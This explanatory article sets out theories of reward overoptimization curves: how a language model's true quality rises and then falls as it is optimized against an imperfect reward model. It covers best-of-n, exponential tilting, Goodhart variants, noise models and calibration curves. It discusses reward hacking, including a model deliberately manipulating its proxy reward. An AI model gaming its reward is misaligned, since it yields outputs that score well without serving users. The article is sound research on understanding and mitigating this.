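# Why reward overoptimization curves have the shape they do: theoretical explanations

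## What is a reward overoptimization curve, and what about it needs explaining?

A reward overoptimization curve shows how the quality of an AI system's output changes with the amount of optimization against an imperfect measure of that quality. As optimization increases, the measured score keeps rising, while the actual quality often rises at first, then levels off and falls. The best-known curves come from language models. Having people judge every answer a language model gives during training would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimize the language model against those predictions.

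The true reward is the quantity developers want to raise, and the proxy reward is the imperfect score used in its place. An output's proxy error is its proxy reward minus its true reward. For example, if a reward model has learned from its training examples that long answers tend to be good, a padded answer earns a high proxy reward but a middling true reward, so its proxy error is large and positive.

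Optimizing hard against an imperfect proxy reward does not always make outputs worse. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, every score is wrong, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so harder selection does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that imperfection alone does not determine the shape of the curve. The familiar rise and fall must therefore depend on more specific properties of the errors, such as how large they are and which outputs they affect.

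### Measuring how far optimization has gone

The horizontal axis of the curve shows the amount of optimization against the proxy. It starts at the base policy, which is the model's probability distribution over outputs before any of this optimization. For example, the base policy might answer a yes-or-no question with yes half the time and no half the time.

Optimization replaces this distribution with another, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new one has moved. It is the logarithm of an output's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over outputs drawn from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that always answers yes has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the fifty-fifty base policy. OpenAI gives a general rule in a post on best-of-n sampling: if an optimizer keeps drawing outputs until one lands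 in a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the base policy. Drawing until an output is in the top 1% therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to optimize a proxy needs no further training of the language model. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 4, the model writes four answers and the user sees whichever one scores highest. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the base policy is

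KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and the derivation is short. Only ranks matter for the choice, so replace each output's proxy reward with its quantile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The largest of n such draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. The average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density is log n + (n − 1)(−1/n). This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and to 10.0 for n = 60,000. At the upper end, each further nat takes almost three times as many samples.

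The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their example, a model with two equally likely outputs can never move more than log 2 from its base policy, even though the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice. For n = 60,000, their condition requires every output to have a probability far below one in 3.6 billion. Long answers will usually meet this condition, but a two-word answer may well not.

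Exponential tilting reweights all outputs instead of selecting one. It multiplies each output's base probability by exp(λ × proxy reward), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the only two possible outputs have equal base probabilities and proxy rewards of 0 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 73% with λ = 1 and 95% with λ = 3.

This rule is the exact solution to a problem that developers often set for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that adjusts a model's weights towards higher-scoring outputs. The problem is to maximize the average proxy reward minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base policy, so a larger λ means a weaker penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result by showing that, for any policy μ, the objective equals (1/λ) × (log Z − KL(μ‖tilted policy)), where Z is the rescaling constant. KL divergence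 is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the tilted policy maximizes the objective.

### The founding experiment

The true reward is hard to measure because human judgements are expensive and the effects are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the "gold reward". A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and held back the rest for testing.

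Then they optimized the language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averages zero. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are coefficients that depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the data behind it.

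The gold reward peaks where the curve's slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β exp(α/β − 1).

The two curves also differ in how far past their peaks they return to zero, where the policy is no better than the base policy. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the peak's d, and so at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve does so at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. For example, with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes roughly 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at 25 nats, which would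 take about 200 billion samples, too many to draw in practice.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by fitting functional forms to their data, and derived neither from a model of how a proxy goes wrong. The evidence is better for the best-of-n formula. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. That was a true advance prediction, but a modest extrapolation, because sixty times as many samples raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

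The researchers chose the form for reinforcement learning from several candidates. One candidate, with log(1 + d) in place of log d, extrapolated substantially worse. The chosen form has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers doubt that it holds there. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which curves slightly before growing roughly in proportion to d at larger distances.

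Later work has reproduced the pattern, with some variation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found it qualitatively with open models, using best-of-n up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats). In their main experiment, they also used best-of-n to optimize the average score of five proxies, and this led to overoptimization only when they had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. A downturn is common, but an experiment can use too few samples to reach it.

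### What a theory has to account for

Early on, the gold reward under best-of-n rises with the square root of the KL divergence, so the first nat adds about as much reward as the next three together. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) partly explains this with a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. In this model, a policy within K nats of the base policy gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This ceiling applies even with a perfect proxy, so it doesn't explain how far below it the true reward falls when the proxy is flawed.

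A theory must also explain why the gap between proxy reward and true reward widens as optimization proceeds, and why the true reward eventually falls. These are different facts, because if each extra point of proxy reward brought half a point of true reward, the gap would keep widening but the true reward would never fall. Ideally, a theory would also explain some smaller regularities. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger. True reward also peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, which they had not expected.

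The difference between a gap and a downturn corresponds to an older distinction about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind the adage. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy partly selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches extreme scores at which the proxy's usual relation to the goal no longer holds.

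Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates both the regressional and extremal effects with basketball. In the regressional example, height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties is probably a worse player than the best man who is 6′3″. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can arise. The learned relationship between proxy and goal may be a simplification that is accurate only over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some boundary. Their other categories are causal Goodhart, where an intervention changes the proxy without affecting the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where other agents exploit the proxy for their own ends.

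Gao and colleagues conjecture that regressional Goodhart accounts for the amount by which α falls short of the slope of the proxy reward, and that extremal Goodhart is mostly responsible for β. If true reward and noise are independent and Gaussian, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy reward, so such noise can flatten the curve but cannot bend it downwards. They suggest that the curve bends downwards because the reward model fails on outputs unlike those in its training data. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they are more robust.

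The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment does not test it by varying the two mechanisms separately. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits it awkwardly. Below d = 1 the logarithm is negative, so a larger β raises the gold reward there and lowers it only above d = 1. Switching from nats to bits would also change α by an amount that depends on β, so it is hard to read either coefficient as a pure measure of one mechanism. The best-of-n formula does not have this problem.

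### Gradual and sudden divergence

Stopping optimization in time requires knowing how quickly the true reward can diverge from the proxy. The divergence is gradual if a small step along a stated axis changes the true reward by a small amount, and sudden if the change is large. The axis might be KL divergence, n, λ or the number of training steps, and a divergence that is gradual along one axis can be sudden along another.

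Suppose a base policy almost always produces outputs with proxy reward 0 and true reward 0, but once in a million draws produces an output with proxy reward 10 and true reward −1. Exponential tilting raises the probability of this rare output to about 2% at λ = 1 and over 98% at λ = 1.8. The true reward falls sharply when plotted against λ, but almost linearly when plotted against KL divergence, which rises from 0.2 to 13.5 nats over the same range. Best-of-n with n = 60,000 would select the rare output only about 6% of the time.

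The shape of a real curve also depends on its horizontal axis. The fitted best-of-n curve starts with slope α when plotted against d, the square root of KL divergence, but starts vertically when plotted against KL divergence. Under best-of-n, tens of thousands of extra samples may increase d only slightly. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

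The curve also rises and falls cleanly only when averaged over many prompts. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner is "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it is a sentence about a tornado, with a far higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. By n = 30,000 it is a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

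*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change that occurs as a system scales up, and therefore as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. One of the simple models in Manheim and Garrabrant contains a literal jump, with the goal equal to the proxy plus one constant below a threshold and the proxy plus a different constant above it.

But *Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives a mathematical example of extremal Goodhart with no threshold in the relation between proxy and goal. The proxy and goal are correlated Gaussian variables, restricted to a large disc. Picking the sample with the highest proxy value out of k improves both at first. As k grows, the pick approaches the point on the disc where the proxy is greatest, and the goal falls back to its average.

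The curves that Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal Goodhart bend gradually, over several nats. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the proxy on purpose. They warn that once it appears, it may cause abrupt changes that break the trends they measured.

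## What does a proxy made of true reward plus noise predict?

The simplest mathematical model of an imperfect proxy treats its errors as random noise. Each output has a true reward X and a proxy reward X + Z, where Z is the proxy's error. Across outputs from the base policy, X and Z are independent and normally distributed, so the proxy overrates bad outputs as often, and by as much, as good ones. Gao and colleagues use this model as their toy example of regressional Goodhart. The model gives formulas for the whole curve, so we can check which features of the measured curves noise can explain.

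The true reward has standard deviation σ, and the noise has standard deviation τ. We can assume that X and Z both average zero under the base policy, because only differences from the average matter. The variances of independent variables add, so the proxy reward has variance σ² + τ².

### The true reward behind a high score

Suppose an output has a proxy reward of s. To find its expected true reward, let k = σ²/(σ² + τ²), the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. Subtract k times the proxy reward from the true reward and call what is left the remainder. The covariance between the remainder and the proxy is σ² − k(σ² + τ²), which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. This leaves

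E[X | X + Z = s] = k × s.

If the averages are not zero, the same rule applies to deviations from them. When the proxy reward is some amount above its average, the expected true reward is k times that amount above its own average.

With σ = τ = 1, k is 0.5, so an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With τ = 3, k is 0.1, and the same answer has an expected true reward of 0.4. The expected true reward is lower than the proxy reward because true rewards of 4 are very rare, so an answer that scores 4 is more likely to combine a fairly good true reward with a positive error.

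The noise need not be normal if it is small enough. In their appendix, Gao and colleagues consider noise of any continuous shape that stays within a narrow band around its mean. They expand the density f of the true reward around the score s and find an expected true reward of about s + τ² × f′(s)/f(s). Where higher rewards are rarer than slightly lower ones, f′(s) is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. For a normal true reward, f′(s)/f(s) = −s/σ², which gives s(1 − τ²/σ²). This matches k × s up to terms much smaller than τ². The result holds for a fixed score as the noise shrinks, but it need not hold for a search that keeps reaching higher scores while the noise stays the same size. In such a search, the shape of the noise can matter a great deal.

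### From one score to a whole curve

Best-of-n and exponential tilting both change an output's probability based only on its proxy reward. The average true reward therefore stays at k times the average proxy reward, no matter how strong the optimization is.

For best-of-n, let m(n) be the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning output has an average proxy reward of √(σ² + τ²) × m(n). Multiplying by k gives its average true reward,

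ρσ × m(n),

where ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²) is the correlation between proxy reward and true reward. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from What We HAVE*, derived the same formula for a robot that faces objects it cannot read by sight, such as a door that might need a push or a pull. The robot samples several candidate actions and carries out the one that a learned verifier scores highest. In simulations with 10,000 trials per setting, the average gain stayed close to the formula.

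For large n, m(n) grows like √(2 log n), but the approximation improves slowly. For n = 1,000, √(2 log n) is 3.72, while m(n) is 3.24.

Exponential tilting multiplies the proxy's normal density, which has mean zero and variance v = σ² + τ², by exp(λs) and rescales the result to integrate to one. The multiplication changes the exponent to −s²/(2v) + λs, and completing the square gives −(s − λv)²/(2v) + λ²v/2. The tilted proxy rewards are therefore still normal with variance v, but their mean is now λv instead of zero. The constant term, λ²v/2, is the logarithm of the rescaling constant.

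The KL divergence of a tilted policy from the base policy is λ times the average proxy reward minus the logarithm of the rescaling constant, a step that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also uses. Here this comes to λ²v − λ²v/2 = λ²v/2. Solving for λ gives an average proxy reward of √v × √(2 KL), and multiplying by k gives an average true reward of

ρσ√(2 KL).

The table shows the results for σ = τ = 1.

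| n | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward, best-of-n | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, tilting at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.87 |

With n = 1,000, best-of-n has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base policy, and its outputs have an average proxy reward of 4.58. Half of that, 2.29, is true reward and the rest is noise. Tilting does slightly better at the same KL divergence because it achieves the highest average proxy reward possible at that divergence. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is exact in this example. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs, no two share a score, and the scores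 have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

### A square-root rise with no fall

In this example, the true reward under tilting equals d, the square root of the KL divergence, and the proxy reward equals 2d. The first nat adds 1.0 to the true reward, while going from 5.9 to 6.9 nats adds 0.2. More noise lowers the whole true-reward curve without changing its shape. The KL divergence needed to reach a given true reward is proportional to 1/ρ², so raising τ from 1 to 3 multiplies the required KL divergence by five.

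True reward can rise with the square root of KL whether the proxy is noisy or perfect, so the shape of the curve alone can't be used to distinguish the two. With a perfect proxy, ρ is 1 and the true reward reaches the ceiling of σ√(2 KL). Noise multiplies this ceiling by ρ. Mroueh shows that the ceiling also holds for any reward whose distribution under the base policy has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with σ² as the variance of that normal distribution.

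The gap between proxy and true reward also widens in proportion to d, but in this model that means only that the proxy's scores are too extreme. If developers multiplied every proxy reward by k, the gap would disappear, because the rescaled score would be an unbiased prediction of the true reward. The ranking of outputs would stay the same, so best-of-n would select the same outputs and get the same true reward.

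*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) gives another way to measure the harm. It includes a proposition that when two rewards are jointly normal, the KL divergence between the policies tilted by each is half the variance of their difference. Tilting by λ times the proxy instead of λ times the true reward therefore leads to a policy λ²τ²/2 nats from the intended one. For the tilted policy at 5.9 nats in the example, that is about 3 nats, or about half. This proportion is the same at every λ, so the optimized policy moves steadily away from the intended one as λ grows.

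But in this model the true reward never falls, because it stays at k times the average proxy reward and k is positive. Gao and colleagues tested this by plotting gold reward against proxy reward for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and the gold reward still rose and then fell. This plot is stronger evidence than the usual curve because it leaves out KL divergence. They concluded that either the noise violates the model's assumptions or some other kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

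The proxy scores also depart from the model, though by less. With normal scores, the average proxy reward under best-of-n bends very slightly upwards when plotted against d, since m(n)/d rises from 1.30 at n = 10 to 1.34 at n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues found a slight downward bend. The proxy reward under best-of-n depends only on the distribution of the base policy's scores, so this suggests that very high proxy scores were rarer than a normal distribution implies.

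### What α measures

In the fitted best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), the noise model gives a value for α and sets β to zero. Under tilting, the true reward has slope √2 × σ²/√(σ² + τ²) against d, while the proxy reward has slope √2 × √(σ² + τ²). The difference between the slopes is √2 × τ²/√(σ² + τ²), which is zero without noise. This difference is the shortfall in α that Gao and colleagues attribute to regressional Goodhart. The ratio of the true slope to the proxy slope is k, which is easier to interpret because it is the fraction of each extra proxy point that is true reward.

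If this reading is right, replacing the reward model during training cannot remove the shortfall. Developers often collect fresh human judgements as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues work out what their reinforcement learning formula implies for k′ such rounds, each covering a distance d/k′. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then earns (d/k′)(α − β log(d/k′)), and the total is

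d(α − β log d + β log k′).

The extra rounds add βd log k′ and leave the α term unchanged. Fresh data would therefore reduce the failures behind β, but each new reward model would be as noisy as the last. The formula must fail for very large k′, since it implies unlimited improvement as rounds get shorter.

At least for reinforcement learning, α probably reflects more than noise. A reward model with less noise has a higher ρ, so if α reflected only noise, it should increase with reward model quality. For best-of-n, α did change smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, however, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A thousandfold increase in size is unlikely to have left the noise unchanged, especially since β fell over the same range.

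### Testing the model with reward-model accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it prefers the better answer. If the model's errors are normally distributed noise, accuracy should determine what fraction of each proxy point is lost to noise, because accuracy and k both depend only on the ratio τ/σ. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derived this relationship and tested it.

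They express accuracy as an integral and evaluate it numerically. A standard result about correlated normal variables gives the same quantity in closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to ρ = 0.71 and k = 0.5, as in the worked example above. At 90% accuracy, 90% of each extra proxy point is true reward, but at 60% accuracy, only about 10% is. Reward models with moderately different benchmark accuracies should therefore differ greatly in how much true reward they yield.

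To get many pairs of gold and proxy rewards, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, for a total of 90 pairs. They then optimized a language model against each reward model on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. They used best-of-n with n = 1,280, or about 6.2 nats, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty.

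For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained by optimizing the proxy by the gold reward gained by optimizing the gold model directly. Under the noise model, these gains are ρσ × m(n) and σ × m(n) for best-of-n, so the ratio should equal ρ. Accuracy would then rank the proxies perfectly by this ratio, apart from sampling error. The measured rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results.

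The benchmark's answers came from a variety of models, so its accuracy scores might have measured the proxies on the wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy on answers from the language model they were optimizing. The correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO, so the change did not make accuracy a good predictor. Using five answers per prompt and other measures of agreement gave a higher correlation than a single pair of sampled answers, but it reached only about 0.68.

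Swapping the gold and proxy models leaves accuracy unchanged, because accuracy measures how often the two models agree on pairs of answers. If their scores were jointly normal, the ratio of gains would also stay the same, because the correlation ρ is symmetric. Wen and colleagues report no obvious symmetry in the measured ratios. Some of the asymmetry could come from sampling and, with PPO, from unstable training. But their best-of-n curves also differ in shape depending on the gold model. With a gold model trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly dropped as optimization increased. With a gold model trained on data with 15% of labels flipped, it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy.

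Where the errors occur also seems to matter. Accuracy best predicted best-of-n results when it was measured on pairs of a middling and a poor answer, and PPO results when it was measured on pairs of a very good and a middling answer. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further into high-reward outputs, so errors there matter more. The noise model instead assumes that errors are equally large at every level of true reward, so a single number describes the proxy everywhere.

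Gao and colleagues had guessed, more optimistically, that reward models with the same validation loss, a measure of error on held-out comparisons, would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size or amount of training data. Their results at n = 1,000 gave weak evidence for this. The findings are compatible because all of the proxies in Gao and colleagues' study learned from one gold model's labels. Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy was a much better guide among reward models of different sizes trained on the same data than among reward models trained on different data. Accuracy may work well for comparing reward models that make similar errors and badly for comparing those that err in different ways.

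### How much reward the training data can support

So far, τ has been a fixed number. In practice, the noise depends on how many comparisons the developers collected. Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward any policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats from the base policy. They find a gain of order

σ√(min(log M, K)).

Either the KL budget or the data sets the limit, whichever runs out first.

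Their model starts from a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are again independent and normal with mean μ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, independently of the others. For example, if p is 1%, about one response in a hundred is a sensible answer to a given prompt. Each comparison involves two responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt. The base policy also chooses without any information about rewards, so its average true reward is μ. The optimized policy sees all the comparisons and then picks an admissible response.

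The KL half of the upper bound's proof uses a general inequality. The average of any function f under a distribution P is at most the KL divergence of P from Q plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P describe the optimized policy, Q the base policy, and f the chosen response's reward above μ, multiplied by some t > 0. Under the base policy, the choice is independent of the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives the bound K/t + tσ²/2, whose smallest value over t is σ√(2K).

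In the data half, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Its gain therefore cannot exceed the average of G, the highest reward above μ among responses that are both admissible and in the data, or zero if none of them beats μ. At most about 2pM responses meet both conditions. The largest of several exponentials is no more than their sum, so the average of exp(tG) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms limits the average of G to log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This has the same form as the limit from the KL half, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

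Because of the logarithm, extra data raises this limit only slowly. With p = 1%, the limit is about 2.3σ for 600 comparisons and 4.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it.

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues use all the comparisons on a small group of about √(2M) responses, pairing each member with every other. With M = 300,000, the group has 774 members. If the labels are accurate, the comparisons give the group's full ranking. When a prompt arrives, the base policy picks uniformly among the group's admissible members. The optimized policy draws a random subset of about exp(K) of them, or takes all of them if there are fewer, and picks the highest-ranked one.

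Choosing the best of s responses instead of a random one uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. Its gain is the average maximum of s normal draws, which grows like σ√(2 log s). This policy is best-of-n with a ranking in place of a proxy score. If the budget is too small to always choose the better of two responses, the policy draws two and favours the better one only slightly.

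The construction also works with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response is more likely to win a comparison when its advantage is larger. They rank responses by the fraction of comparisons each one wins. As the group grows, each response takes part in more comparisons, and the average reward lost to ranking mistakes shrinks to zero.

The construction does not quite reach the upper bound because its M comparisons cover only about √(2M) responses. Its gain therefore depends on log(p√M), while the bound depends on log(pM). For a fixed p and very large M, the gain and the bound differ by a factor of at most √2.

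Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow like log(pM). With ten times as much data, developers could raise K by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples. They can't use the rule to choose an initial K, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. It is also unclear whether K should grow by the full logarithm of M or only half of it, because the bound and the construction don't match.

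### The experimental evidence for the data limit

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 comparison pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs and optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any amount of optimization.

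They fitted this peak with the predicted form, a + b√(log M), and with three alternatives. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n with accurate labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, log M for 99.0%, √M for 80.3% and M for 57.1%. Across all proxy sizes and both optimization methods, the predicted form accounted for 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation with accurate labels. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the accurate ones, it accounted for 94.7% to 96.3%, and log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy.

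These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they support the exact formula less strongly. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, and over such a short range its square root is almost a straight line in log M. Statistical tests favoured the square root over the straight line for the two larger proxies with accurate labels, but could not distinguish them for the smallest. The free constant a also makes the fit more flexible than the theorem allows. However, the pattern appeared even though the gold rewards were not normal and were skewed towards low scores in all four prompts the researchers examined, so the result may not depend much on the assumption of normality.

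The theorem explains why true reward has a ceiling, but not why it would fall. An upper bound also holds for a policy that always picks the worst response. In the construction, true reward cannot fall. The proxy is the expected true reward of each response given all the comparisons, so any policy that chooses based on those comparisons has the same average proxy reward and average true reward. A larger K allows more policies, so the proxy reward of the best one, and therefore its true reward, either rises or stays the same. Once the data run out, further optimization leaves true reward unchanged.

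Aouad and colleagues warn that letting K grow faster than the data allow risks overoptimization. Their theorem does not cover this risk, which arises because a trained reward model need not equal the expected true reward given its data. In the normal noise model, multiplying the proxy by k would correct it without changing the order of the outputs. If the correction would change the order, so that some higher scores go with lower expected true reward, harder optimization can reduce true reward.

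## What must be true of the proxy for the true reward to turn down?

Under best-of-n and exponential tilting, the true reward can turn down only if outputs with higher proxy rewards have lower true rewards on average over some range of proxy scores. Normally distributed noise never creates such a range, but other kinds of error can. The calibration curve, which plots average true reward against proxy reward, shows whether a given proxy has such a range and at which scores.

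### The calibration curve

If we sample many outputs from the base policy and sort them by proxy reward, each output has a quantile u, the fraction of outputs that score lower. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at quantile u. On maths problems, for example, the true reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 70% of answers at the 90th percentile are correct but only 50% at the 99th, then Q(0.9) = 0.7 and Q(0.99) = 0.5, so the curve falls somewhere between u = 0.9 and u = 0.99.

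The calibration curve determines the true reward of best-of-n for every n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a short proof. Each of the n draws is equally likely to win, so the winner's average true reward is n times what the first draw contributes, counting its true reward if it wins and zero if it loses. A first draw at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 draws all have lower quantiles, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over u gives

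V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where V(n) is the average true reward under best-of-n.

The formula uses the ranks of the outputs but not their scores, so stretching the top scores apart doesn't change V(n). The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts most of the weight on the top of the curve. When n is large, the winner comes from the top 1/n of outputs about 63% of the time. Even at n = 64, almost half of the winners are above the 99th percentile.

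*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes an example with a simple exact solution. Its calibration curve is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. The curve rises slowly, peaks at u = 12/13 (about 0.92), and drops to zero at u = 1. Integrating over it gives a true reward proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). The true reward is 0.19 at n = 1, reaches 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, and falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. It starts to fall when the top 1/n of outputs covers only the part of the curve beyond the peak.

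The same researchers also produced a downturn with real text. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. Their proxy used the same scores except at the top, where they reversed the order so that better summaries scored lower. Whether they reversed the top 5% or as much as the top 20%, the true reward under best-of-n eventually fell, even though the proxy matched the true reward for at least 80% of the summaries.

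### What one more sample adds

A second formula shows more directly which part of the curve matters at a given n. Gui and colleagues prove that

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q over a tiny step in u. An extra draw makes a difference only if it beats the best of the first n. The true reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The chance that the old winner lies below a given level u and the new draw lies above it is uⁿ × (1 − u), so each change in Q counts with that weight.

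The weight is greatest at u = n/(n + 1), so the change in true reward from 99 samples to 100 depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 99th percentile. More samples can reduce the true reward under best-of-n only if the calibration curve falls over some range, because if Q never falls, every term in the integral is zero or positive.

A falling stretch in Q isn't always enough to make the true reward turn down. Suppose Q(u) = u, except that it is 0.1 lower between u = 0.50 and u = 0.51. The true reward still rises with every extra sample, because the dip never outweighs the rise on either side.

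A fall confined to the very top can also stay hidden until n is large. Gui and colleagues show that changing Q only in the top fraction δ of outputs changes V(n) by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. A defect in the top 0.01% can therefore change the result at n = 100 by at most 1% of that range, but it can determine almost the entire result at n = 100,000. So a best-of-n curve that has risen at every n tested could still fall at a larger n.

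### The slope under tilting

Exponential tilting depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, so the best-of-n formulas do not apply to it. But there is a simple formula for its slope. When λ increases slightly, the logarithm of an output's probability changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the policy's current average proxy reward. Outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying each output's true reward by this rate and averaging gives

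d(true reward)/dλ = Cov(true reward, proxy reward).

The covariance is taken over outputs of the current tilted policy, not the base policy. It is positive when outputs with higher proxy scores tend to have higher true rewards.

As before, the KL divergence is λ times the average proxy reward minus the logarithm of the rescaling constant. As λ increases, the average proxy reward grows at a rate equal to its variance, Var(proxy reward), and the logarithm of the rescaling constant grows at a rate equal to the average proxy reward. Two of the resulting terms cancel, which leaves

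d(KL)/dλ = λ × Var(proxy reward).

Dividing the first slope by the second gives

d(true reward)/d(KL) = (1/λ) × Cov(true reward, proxy reward)/Var(proxy reward).

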